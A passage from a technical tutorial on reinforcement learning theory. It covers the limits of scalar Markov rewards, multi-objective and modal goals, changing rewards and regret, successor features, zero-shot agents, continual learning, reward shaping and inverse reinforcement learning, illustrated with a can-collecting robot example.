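Peter Vamplew and colleagues answered *Reward is Enough* with *Scalar reward is not enough*, which argues that important aspects of intelligence need several rewards at once. Skalse and Abate describe the paper as relying on qualitative arguments and biological evidence. They prove that if several rewards determine how good a policy is, a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards' expected returns.

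The reason is again that expected return is linear in the visit counts d_π(s,a). A linear function that depends only on the values of certain other linear functions has to be a weighted sum of them. (Skalse and Abate compare the result to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under similar conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.)

Fairness is a simple goal that isn't a weighted sum. Suppose a robot can collect two cans a day from either of two offices, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller of the two offices' daily averages. A robot that always goes to the same office scores 0. One that tosses a coin each morning to choose an office averages one can a day from each and scores 1. Under a weighted sum, the coin-tossing robot's score would be the average of the scores for the two fixed choices, so it could not beat both.

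Whether memory helps depends on what the designer means by fairness. Each day, the coin-tossing robot neglects one of the offices. If the designer wants fairness within each day, the right score is the average of the daily minimum, which is 0 for this robot and 1 for one that collects one can from each office every day. The daily minimum assigns a utility to each history, so this goal satisfies the four axioms, and adding the day's counts to the state makes the reward Markov. The minimum of the averages violates independence, and adding memory to the state doesn't change that.

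Strict priorities violate continuity instead. If safety always comes before cans, no number of extra cans makes up for any loss of expected safety, so there is no break-even gamble. With finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking, but the designer has to know how much the returns can vary to choose that weight.

Even an ordinary sum of rewards can be impossible to express as a Markov reward if its parts have different discount factors. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 2 points discounted at 0.5 and 1.5 points discounted at 0.9. At the start, the first option is better. One step later, the second is better, because the options discounted back to the start are worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, although nothing in the environment has changed. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Pitis and others that the best policy for such sums may have to change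 over time. Adding the step number to the state fixes this.

### Goals about what could happen

Skalse and Abate also describe goals that they call modal, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". This goal requires the agent to keep a return possible, even if it never returns.

The same history can meet a goal in one environment and fail it in another. Suppose a robot's goal is to collect a can while still being able to get back out. It rolls down a step into a storeroom and collects the can. In one building there is also a ramp it could leave by, and in another there isn't. The robot has seen and done the same things in both, but it has met the goal only in the building with the ramp. Recording more of the past doesn't help, because the difference lies in the transition probabilities. The goal conflicts with the prior assumption that goals are preferences over histories,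 rather than with any of the axioms.

A Markov reward can express a modal goal in any one environment, for example by penalising each state from which the robot can't return. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does so in every environment, unless the goal doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The designer would therefore have to work out which states are dangerous in each building, although agents normally learn how a building works by themselves.

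In one proposed method for a modal goal, such as always being able to return to the start, the agent keeps a second set of Q-learning estimates for the task of returning. The main reward shrinks towards zero in states where those estimates are low. The method was proposed without being tested. Modal goals may be worth the extra work if a designer trains a robot in an imperfect simulation, since avoiding states from which an accident is possible leaves more room for error than avoiding only accidents that happen in the simulation.

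### Remedies and what they cost

Most of these goals have a remedy, but only some remedies keep the equations on which value iteration and policy iteration depend.

| Remedy | Goals it adds | Bellman equations |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the state | those that depend on the past | all hold, with more states |
| Reward machine | those that need a fixed amount of memory | all hold for pairs of environment state and machine state |
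| Vector reward | trade-offs other than weighted sums | one per reward for a fixed policy, none for the best policy |
| Constrained or convex MDP | limits on averages, or how an agent spreads its visits | the optimality equation no longer holds for the goal itself |
| Stock with return distributions | many that depend on the whole distribution of returns | hold for distributions, under conditions on the goal |

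A reward machine is an automaton with a finite number of internal states that runs alongside the environment. It moves between these states in response to what the agent does and applies an ordinary Markov reward at each move. The two-office task needs three internal states, for "nothing collected yet", "last item a can" and "last item paper". With n environment states and m machine states, the combined problem has at most nm states. A reward machine can't track a running total that has no upper limit, because that would need infinitely many states.

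With a vector reward, the agent can still evaluate a fixed policy, because each component has its own expected return and its own Bellman equation. It can't take a maximum over vectors, so the improvement step is lost. Skalse and Abate suggest a policy gradient instead. If U is a smooth score that depends on the expected returns J₁, …, J_k, then

∇U = Σ_i (∂U/∂J_i) ∇J_i

Each update is an ordinary policy gradient step for a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change as the policy changes.

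Constrained MDPs limit other expected returns besides the one being maximised, as in the energy example. In convex MDPs, the objective is a curved function of the visit counts d_π(s,a), such as how evenly the agent spreads its visits. In both, the best policy may have to act at random, and there may be no policy that is best from every starting state.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, recover more of the theory by adding one number to the state. This number, the stock, starts at a chosen value c₀ and changes after each reward:

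cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

For the robot's short run of rewards 2, −3 and 1 with γ = 0.9, a stock that starts at 0 becomes 2.22, −0.86 and 0.15. Multiplying the last number by 0.9³ gives the run's discounted return of 0.11. More generally,

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

An agent that knows its stock can therefore control the distribution of the whole return by controlling the distribution of the return still to come. The method stores a full distribution of returns for each combination of state, stock and action, whereas ordinary methods store an average. Under the Bellman equation, the return has the same distribution as the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state and stock.

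Ávila Pires and colleagues use this to maximise expected utilities and conditional value-at-risk, which is the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Multiplying returns by γᵗ must not change how the goal ranks their distributions. A square-root utility meets this condition, because scaling every return by 0.9 scales every utility by √0.9. A variance penalty doesn't, because the same scaling multiplies the mean by 0.9 and the variance by 0.81. Even without discounting, a variance penalty still has the replanning problem.

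Adding the stock makes the problem much larger. The stock can be any real number, so even the robot with two battery levels has infinitely many states. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore combined the method with a neural network. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its stock.

### How the formalisms rank

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying goals. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, considering only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone.

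Some formalisms score each run and then average the scores, while others average over runs first and then score the result. The two kinds of fairness differ in the same way. Scoring each run by an arbitrary function of a single return is as expressive as giving every possible run its own utility, because one can choose rewards so that no two runs have the same return. The return then identifies the whole history, but such a function would be of little use to a learning agent.

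Averaging first can express goals that no utility over runs can. For example, a designer may want a result to happen with a probability of at least 50% and not care how far above 50% it goes, but any utility that favours the result makes a higher probability better. To reach its full expressive power, averaging first needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state.

Several practical formalisms can't be ranked by which goals they can express. Linear temporal logic, which states conditions such as "eventually press the button", can express goals that discounted reward machines can't. Suppose an agent presses the button with probability 1% at each step. It will eventually press it with probability 1, so it fully satisfies the condition, whereas an agent that never tries fails completely. With a reward of 1 for the first press and γ = 0.9, the first agent's expected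 return is only 0.09, and this falls smoothly to 0 as the chance per step falls to 0. Conversely, discounted reward machines can rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best in a deterministic environment, but a temporal-logic formula can't, because it is either true or false of a run. Average reward can't express a preference about only the first part of a run, whereas temporal logic and discounted rewards can.

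Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They prove how the formalisms compare in expressiveness, but only suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

### Separate reward dimensions for language models

The same choice arises when developers train language models on human preferences, since a reward model usually reduces helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style to one number. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) combined three dimensions later in the process. As in GRPO, the model being trained writes a group of answers to each prompt, here eight. A separate preference model compares the answers on each dimension. The method rescales the results for each dimension by their own average and standard deviation before adding the dimensions together,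 with weights that depend on the prompt.

Suppose length scores have a standard deviation of 10 and accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1. If an answer is one standard deviation above average on length and one below on accuracy, its total is 9 points above average when the raw scores are added, but exactly average when the scores are rescaled to the same standard deviation and weighted equally. Rescaling therefore prevents length from dominating simply because its scores vary more.

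Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the method won 56.51% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after correcting for length, against 41.92% for GRPO with a single reward. Its answers were also shorter. The more detailed preference model doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because two other training methods did slightly worse with it than with a single-number reward model of the same size. But Umer and colleagues also added a monitor that changes the weights when one dimension begins to dominate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the dimensions apart.

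The method still gives each answer one number, but that number doesn't come from a fixed reward. The standard deviations depend on all eight answers, so replacing one answer can reverse the order of two others.

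## Where the proofs need the reward to stay the same

Even when a Markov reward expresses a goal exactly, the main results about values and policies hold only if that reward stays the same. The standard setting assumes a reward function r(s,a) that "does not change over time" (*Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards*, 2019).

Suppose people in the office start bringing more cans, so that the reward for waiting rises from 1 to 1.5 per step at either battery level. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever on a low battery is worth 15. Recharging on low and searching on high is still worth 12.41 from a low battery, because a robot with that policy never waits. The best action on a low battery therefore changes from recharging to waiting. Searching is still best on a high battery. The optimal value rises from 13.79 to 15.91 on high and from 12.41 to 15 on low.

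### Random rewards and changing rewards

The proofs still hold when the reward is random, as long as its distribution is fixed. Searching on a low battery already gives a random reward, and the proofs use only its average. If the office tossed a coin after every wait to choose a reward of 1 or 1.5, the expected reward for waiting would be 1.25 at every step. The best policy would be to search when the battery is high and wait when it is low, and the values of those two states would be 13.86 and 12.5.

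Now suppose the reward for waiting alternates between 1 and 1.5 at each step. The long-run average is still 1.25, but the expected reward now depends on the time step. A robot that knows the pattern can wait whenever the reward for waiting is 1.5, and otherwise search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. Its expected return is at least 14.60 from a high battery and 13.17 from a low one, well above the values with the coin.

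### The steps that use a fixed reward

The proof that the Bellman optimality equation has only one solution compares Tu with Tv for two lists of values u and v. The reward cancels because it is the same in both. If the reward changes from round to round, each round has its own operator T. Each operator still brings any two lists closer together, but the operators have different fixed points, so value iteration does not converge to a single list. With the alternating payment, it ends up switching between (14.60, 13.17) after a round with a payment of 1 and (14.64, 13.36) after a round with 1.5. These are the correct values for a robot whose payment alternates at every step, because value iteration adds only one step's reward per round.

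The policy improvement theorem compares the old and new policies under one reward, and its proof applies the same inequality at every later step. Suppose the robot searches when its battery is high and waits when it is low, and it computed the values of this policy when the reward for waiting was 1. On a low battery, recharging looks better than waiting (10.64 against 10), so the improvement step switches to recharging. If the reward for waiting has since risen to 1.5, the switch lowers the value of a low battery from 15 to 12.41.

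The proof that policy iteration stops also relies on a fixed reward. Each round raises the values, so no policy can come up twice, but this argument fails if the reward changes between rounds. In the next table, the reward for waiting alternates from one round to the next, and each round evaluates and improves the policy using the current reward.

| Round | Payment for waiting | Policy evaluated | Value of high, low | Next policy |
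|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | always wait | 10, 10 | search on high, wait on low |
| 2 | 1.5 | search on high, wait on low | 15.91, 15 | no change |
| 3 | 1 | search on high, wait on low | 11.82, 10 | search on high, recharge on low |
| 4 | 1.5 | search on high, recharge on low | 13.79, 12.41 | always wait |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the algorithm repeats these four rounds forever. With the usual stopping rule, it would instead stop in round 2, just before the payment changed back. Each evaluation treats the current payment as permanent, although it lasts only one round.

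Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning requires a mean reward that depends only on the state and action. If the reward changes, the deck of recorded steps in their card game mixes old and new rewards, and the average may match neither. Shrinking step sizes also make the estimates slow to follow a change. After 1,000 waits at a reward of 1, an agent with a step size of 1/n needs another 1,000 at 1.5 to raise its estimate of the reward to 1.25, and 9,000 to raise it to 1.45. A constant step size of 0.1 closes 90% of the gap in 22 waits, but the proof no longer guarantees convergence.

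Finally, one fixed rule is optimal in an ordinary MDP because the agent faces the same remaining problem at every step. With a changing reward rₜ, each step has its own optimal values:

v*ₜ(s) = max_a [ rₜ(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v*ₜ₊₁(s′) ]

If the agent knows all future rewards and they are bounded, an optimal policy still exists, but it may have to change over time, as it does for the alternating payment.

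### How far a change in reward can move the values

Suppose two reward functions r and r′ differ by at most δ for every state and action. Under any one policy, the two expected returns from a state then differ by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ)

Take a policy that is optimal for r. Its value under r′ is lower by at most δ/(1−γ), and the optimal value under r′ is at least as high as that. Swapping r and r′ gives the same limit in the other direction, so

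max_s |v*(s; r) − v*(s; r′)| ≤ δ/(1−γ)

For the robot, δ is 0.5 and the bound is 5. The value of always waiting reaches this bound, rising from 10 to 15. The optimal values rise by at most 2.59, because the old optimal policy never waits and so doesn't benefit from the higher reward for waiting.

An agent that keeps its old policy after the change loses at most 2δ/(1−γ), since the value of that policy can fall while the optimal value rises. Here the limit is 10 and the actual loss is 2.59. The best action can change abruptly, but keeping the old one loses little at first. Recharging when the battery is low remains best until the reward for waiting reaches about 1.24, and at 1.25 a robot that still recharges loses 0.09.

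Value iteration still works approximately when the reward drifts slowly. If no reward changes by more than δ per round, the optimal values move by at most δ/(1−γ) per round, and one round of value iteration multiplies the error by at most γ. In the long run the error is at most γδ/(1−γ)², which is 0.09 when δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9.

### Putting the change into the state

The problem with the alternating payment becomes an ordinary MDP if the state includes the current payment as well as the battery level. The MDP then has four states with fixed rewards, so all the theorems apply again. The same change works for any quantity that the agent can see, that determines the reward and that changes with fixed probabilities, such as a price on a display. If the agent can't see the quantity, the problem is partially observable.

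When the reward depends only on the time, the step number can be part of the state. But in an endless task, no state would then ever recur, just as none recurs when the state is the full history. Episodes of fixed length avoid this because the agent meets each step again in the next episode. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate reward function, set of transition probabilities and decision rule for each of the H steps in an episode.

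### Regret against the best fixed policy

If rewards change in no known pattern, no algorithm can guarantee a high total, so Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, measure an agent against what a fixed policy would have achieved. The transition probabilities are known and fixed, while the reward function rₜ may change arbitrarily at every step. One of their examples is a shop manager who can model customers' demand but not future prices. After each step the agent learns the whole of rₜ, including the rewards for actions it didn't take.

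The regret after T steps is the average reward per step of the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, minus the agent's own average. A large problem has too many policies to treat each one as a candidate, so the algorithm keeps a separate set of action probabilities for each state. At each step, it computes the action values of its current policy as if rₜ were permanent, then shifts some probability towards the actions with higher values.

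The policy iteration in the table makes the same assumption about the current reward, but it switches completely to the action that looks best, so it lacks the guarantee of low regret that small shifts have. Under any one reward, the difference in average reward between a fixed policy π and the agent's current policy equals an average of advantages, weighted by how often π visits each state. Because π is fixed, these weights stay the same even when the reward changes. The total regret is therefore a fixed weighted average of the regrets in separate states, each of which the updates keep small. Because the policy changes slowly, the states the agent visits also stay close to those its current policy would visit in the long run.

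Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the regret per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the proof requires the effect of the starting state to fade under every policy, and the bound depends on how quickly it does. The can-collecting robot fails this condition too, because if it always waits, it stays in the state where it started.

Few agents learn what reward the actions they didn't take would have earned. Neu and György, in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, drop the assumption that they do and prove a bound on total regret of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. At that rate, cutting the regret per step to a tenth takes roughly 1,000 times as many steps, versus 100 times under full information. *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (2009) also gives a version for agents that see only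 the rewards along their own path. *Online Markov decision processes with policy iteration* (2015) adapts policy iteration itself and proves that the total regret of its versions grows more slowly than T.

Low regret doesn't imply good performance if every fixed policy is poor. When the reward for waiting alternates, the best fixed policy is to search on high and recharge on low, which averages 1.33 per step. A robot that waits whenever the reward for waiting is 1.5 gets an average of 1.42. An agent could have no regret and still get 0.08 less per step, on average, than that robot. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) therefore compares the agent with a changing sequence of policies. All these comparisons become harder to interpret if the agent's actions alter the reward function, because another policy would then have faced different rewards.

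### Learning what does not depend on the reward

A higher payment for waiting doesn't change how quickly searching drains the battery. An agent can therefore keep part of what it has learned when the reward changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each transition by a list of features φ and write the reward as a weighted sum φᵀw. The action value is then

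q_π(s,a) = ψ_π(s,a)ᵀw

where the successor features ψ_π(s,a) are the expected discounted sums of the features under π. They satisfy a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward, so temporal-difference learning can estimate them. Only the weights w depend on the reward.

For the robot, two useful features are whether it searches on a high battery and whether it waits. Their weights are 2 and the current payment for waiting. (Searching on a low battery needs a third feature, but neither policy in the table does this.)

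| Policy | Battery at start | Discounted searches | Discounted waits | Value if waiting pays 1 | Value if waiting pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search on high, wait on low | high | 1.82 | 8.18 | 11.82 | 15.91 |
| search on high, wait on low | low | 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| search on high, recharge on low | high | 6.90 | 0 | 13.79 | 13.79 |
| search on high, recharge on low | low | 6.21 | 0 | 12.41 | 12.41 |

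When the payment changes, the robot can recompute both policies' values by multiplication and addition. It can also combine the policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored one if the values are exact. The result extends the policy improvement theorem to several old policies, and it holds because all the values use the same new reward. With the two stored policies, the robot acts optimally at any payment up to 2 without further learning.

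If no stored policy is optimal for the new reward, the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones, multiplied by the largest size of the features. Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building where an agent collects three kinds of object. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. The method's average return was more than twice that of an earlier technique for reusing policies, which had about twice the average return of Q-learning. The agent stored its features and started a new set at each change, so it had to know when the changes happened.

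Jin and colleagues go further and let the agent explore before it receives any reward. For each state and step, the agent creates a reward for reaching that state at that step and learns policies that collect it. It then gathers data by following policies chosen at random from those it has learned. From this data it estimates the transition probabilities, which let it compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function supplied later. The method can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they matter little to any policy's value.

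With S states and A actions, this takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best return, ignoring the dependence on episode length. For a single reward known beforehand, SA/ε² is enough. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the extra factor of S is unavoidable. It arises because preparing for every reward requires estimating the probabilities of the next states, while a single known reward requires only an accurate average of the next state's value.

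Some recent methods are also designed to compute a policy for a new reward almost instantly. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards in a fixed MDP and can then immediately output approximately optimal policies for many reward functions. A common design, the forward-backward representation, learns two functions, F and B. It summarises a new reward as a vector z, the average of B(s)r(s) over sampled states, and estimates action values as F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

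Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained such a model to control a simulated human body and tested it on 45 new rewards. It reached 61% of the score of agents trained from scratch for each reward, and a larger version reached 72%. Human judges found that it carried out the intended behaviours about as often as the specialised agents, and rated its movements more human-like in 83% of cases. The model did poorly on movements far from its motion-capture data, such as those on the ground, and could not handle objects.

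*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar model on a real humanoid robot, which followed new rewards without retraining. This required training the model to cope with limited sensors and varying physical conditions. In simulation, its average return was 221.9 under varied conditions, compared with 299.3 for an idealised version that had access to the full state and faced no such variation.

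*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors of these zero-shot methods to three sources: an incomplete search over policies, a poor representation of the reward and inaccurate learning. In a grid with 104 states, small enough to compute each error exactly, the methods compared had similar total errors, but the errors came from different sources. All of these methods need the transition probabilities to stay fixed, and the agent must receive either the new reward function or enough examples to infer it.

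### Does continual learning need different foundations?

The remedies so far deal with changes in the reward. Since 2024, several researchers have objected more broadly to treating learning as a search for a fixed solution. Abel and colleagues call this view the second dogma of reinforcement learning and propose treating learning as endless adaptation instead. A 2023 definition, discussed in *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), classes a problem as continual reinforcement learning if the best agent never stops learning.

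*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that four habits of the field conflict with the aim of continual learning: using MDPs with their usual assumptions, searching for optimal policies, evaluating agents by expected total reward, and testing them on problems that restart in episodes. These habits support one another. For example, an optimal policy is a natural goal in an MDP, and episodes make its expected return easy to measure. But an agent that settled on a fixed optimal policy would stop learning, and an agent in the real world can't return to an earlier state to try again.

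In their alternative, the next observation may depend on the entire history. They judge an agent by whether it would have done better by switching to some fixed policy from the situations it actually reached. At each step, they compare the expected discounted return from switching to that policy with the return from continuing as the agent. The average amount by which the policy's return exceeds the agent's should shrink to zero or below. Even-Dar and colleagues instead run the fixed policy from the start and let it reach its own states.

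Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure can't generally rank agents, because different agents reach different situations. The measure shows whether an agent adapts well to its situation, but not whether it got into a good one. For example, a robot that has rolled into a storeroom with no exit may have no regret from then on, since no policy could get it out, while a robot that stayed outside may have some.

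Their proposal also keeps one fixed reward function, which depends on the latest action and observation, and they assume the goal satisfies all five axioms of the reward hypothesis. The proposal therefore still assumes a fixed goal, though it drops the assumption of a fixed, repeatable environment. A changing payment for waiting would fit this reward function only if the robot's observations included the payment.

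Much of the case for continual learning depends on the "big world hypothesis", that the world is too complex for any agent to represent fully. A limited agent may then have to keep adapting even if the environment follows fixed rules. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) makes the same point about stationary environments and describes research on continual reinforcement learning as relatively new. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) applies the argument to agents in use, which typically stop learning once deployed, even when they still receive a reward.

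For example, the robot at the two identical doors earns more by alternating left and right turns than by always turning the same way. Alternating is a fixed policy if the state includes the robot's last turn, but otherwise one could call it endless learning, since the robot keeps switching between "always left" and "always right". Whether the best agent ever stops learning therefore depends partly on which policies count as fixed.

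MDPs may also be more compatible with continual learning than the criticism suggests. *Ergodic Risk Measures* argues that an agent can still learn continually under assumptions similar to ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent's early history stops mattering in the long run. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an agent as a program running inside the world it acts in, so it is limited however large it is. The paper proves that such an agent is equivalent to one in a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states. The proofs for finite MDPs don't apply to this agent, because it never sees the full state and can't store a value for every state.

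## Where the reward comes from

Somebody has to supply the reward function, whether it stays fixed or changes over time. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the usual theory takes the reward signal as given and leaves aside how it arises. Barto counts this as an advantage, because the same methods then work whatever produces the signal. But the designer still has to find a reward whose maximisation gives the intended result.

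### What to reward

Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should express what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. A chess program should receive a reward for winning, but none for taking pieces or controlling the centre. If it were rewarded for captures, it might find ways to take pieces even if it lost the game. Knowledge about how to play belongs in the initial policy or the initial value estimates. The program can correct errors in these through experience, but not errors in the reward, because it uses the reward to judge how well it is doing.

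Rewarding only the final result can make learning very slow. If a task takes 20 correct moves in a row and each move has four options, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until it first succeeds, it receives no reward and has nothing to learn from.

Sutton and Barto say that, in practice, designers often find a reward by trial and error. They train an agent and watch what it does. If it fails to learn, learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, they change the reward and try again. The real standard is therefore the designer's own judgement of the behaviour. The method works as long as the designer can recognise bad behaviour and can tolerate some of it.

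### Shaping: extra rewards that keep the best policy

A common way to speed up learning is to add rewards for progress, but these can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start and gained reward on every lap.

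The can-collecting robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose its designer wants it to look after its battery and adds a bonus of 2 for every step that ends with a full battery. Starting from a full battery with γ = 0.9, waiting forever is now worth 30. Searching when the battery is full and recharging when it is low is worth only 26.9, so the robot's best policy is to keep its battery full and never search.

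Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run that starts in s:

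[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + γ²[γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)] + …

Each intermediate term γᵗΦ(Sₜ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after k steps only γᵏΦ(S_k) − Φ(s) remains. The first term goes to zero as k grows. The extra rewards therefore change the return by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. Every policy's value from s changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the optimal policies stay the same.

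If Φ is 10 when the robot's battery is high and 0 when it is low, recharging adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward, and waiting on a high battery adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

| Battery | Action | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Optimal action value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 2 | −3.5 | 3.79 |
| high | wait | 1 | 0 | 3.41 |
| low | search | −0.5 | 4 | 11.29 |
| low | wait | 1 | 1 | 12.17 |
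| low | recharge | 0 | 9 | 12.41 |

The optimal values are now 3.79 and 12.41. The first is 10 lower than before and the second is unchanged, as the theorem requires. Searching on high and recharging on low are still the best actions.

Shaping doesn't always make the task easier. With shaping, recharging on a low battery has the highest immediate reward as well as the highest value. But on a high battery, until the robot learns what follows, searching looks much worse than waiting, because the potential overstates how much more a high battery is worth than a low one. The true difference is only 1.38. The ideal potential is v*. Each action's shaped reward is then q*(s,a) − v*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so even an agent that considers only the next reward acts optimally. However, a designer who knew v* wouldn't need to train the agent.

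Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward doesn't have this form, there is some MDP in which adding it makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can therefore rely only on potentials. In an episodic task, the final state must have a potential of zero, or the extra rewards won't cancel. This is why adding a constant to every reward, which amounts to using the same potential everywhere, is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only in continuing tasks.

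For Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. Suppose one agent learns from shaped rewards with estimates that start at 0, and another learns from the original rewards with estimates that start at Φ(s). Given the same experience, their TD errors are identical at every step, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s) and they rank the actions in each state the same way. The designer can therefore follow Sutton and Barto's advice and put the knowledge in the initial values without changing the reward.

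### Better rewards for limited agents

All this assumes that the agent can eventually find an optimal policy. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied agents whose lives are too short to find one. For each of many candidate reward functions, they let simulated agents learn from that reward in a range of environments, then scored the agents with a separate fitness function that represented what the experimenters wanted.

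In one experiment, an agent's fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best reward function also rewarded not being thirsty, although thirst wasn't part of the fitness function. An agent with unlimited time could have learned the value of drinking from its effect on eating, but a direct reward worked better when time was limited. Barto similarly argues that it can make sense to reward exploration and play directly, because what an animal learns from them helps it survive later.

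For example, at γ = 0.5 the robot ends up waiting forever on a low battery, although its designer cares about the average number of cans per step. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for recharging. On a low battery, recharging is then worth 2.2 and waiting is worth 2, so the robot recharges and averages 4/3 cans per step instead of 1. The bonus makes up for the robot's heavy discounting of future reward, although it isn't part of what the designer wants. Any bonus above 1/3 would also make it recharge.

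Barto cites later computational work by Sorg, Singh and Lewis that supports the explanation that a good reward reduces the harm done by an agent's lack of information, time or efficient learning methods. The advice to reward only the result therefore suits agents that can work out the means for themselves. For other agents, the best reward depends on their limitations and may need to change when those limitations do.

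Rewards meant to encourage exploration can also fail to do so. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the example of a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection mode shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. In play mode, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows.

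One common bonus gives 1/√(n+1) for an observation the agent has already seen n times. Every policy that maximises the sum of this bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection, because the display offers more variety. Rewarding surprising observations has the same result at every discount factor between 0 and 1. By contrast, an undiscounted reward for information about which world the agent is in always favours better exploration, as long as there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability. These results apply to policies that maximise the rewards exactly, and a learning algorithm might still pick up useful information before it reaches such a policy.

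### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Sometimes a designer can't write down a reward but can point to somebody who already does the task well. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the algorithm observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. If the transition probabilities are known, the condition is that no action beats the demonstrated one in any state:

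q_π(s, π(s)) ≥ q_π(s,a) for every s and a

These are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, as in Abel and colleagues' method for a given set of acceptable policies.

The inequalities always have more than one solution. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them, since it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a solution by a positive number or shaping it with any potential gives further solutions. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that are small and that make the demonstrated actions clearly better than the alternatives. This preference selects a reward, but the demonstrated behaviour does not show that it is the right one.

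The uncertainty matters when the agent has to act somewhere new. Suppose someone watches the robot search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, and knows every reward except the penalty for a rescue. They can infer only that the penalty is at least 0.76, so it could be 1, 3 or 3,000.

If the robot moves to an office without a charging base, its best policy depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 1, it should search even on a low battery, because searching is worth 11.75 and waiting is worth 10. With a penalty of 3, always searching is worth only 6.25 from a low battery, so it should wait. If the true penalty is 3, an observer who inferred a penalty of 1 would give the robot a bad policy in the new office, despite having predicted its behaviour perfectly in the old one.

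Imperfect behaviour can reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator follows a softmax policy with β = 1 and, on a low battery, recharges 47% of the time and waits 37% of the time. Then recharging is worth ln(0.47/0.37) = 0.24 more than waiting. We could similarly estimate the rescue penalty from how often the demonstrator searches on a low battery. But this method requires an assumption about how the demonstrator makes mistakes, and it can't reveal a potential, because a potential shifts the values of all actions in a state equally.

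### When the agent sees only some of its rewards

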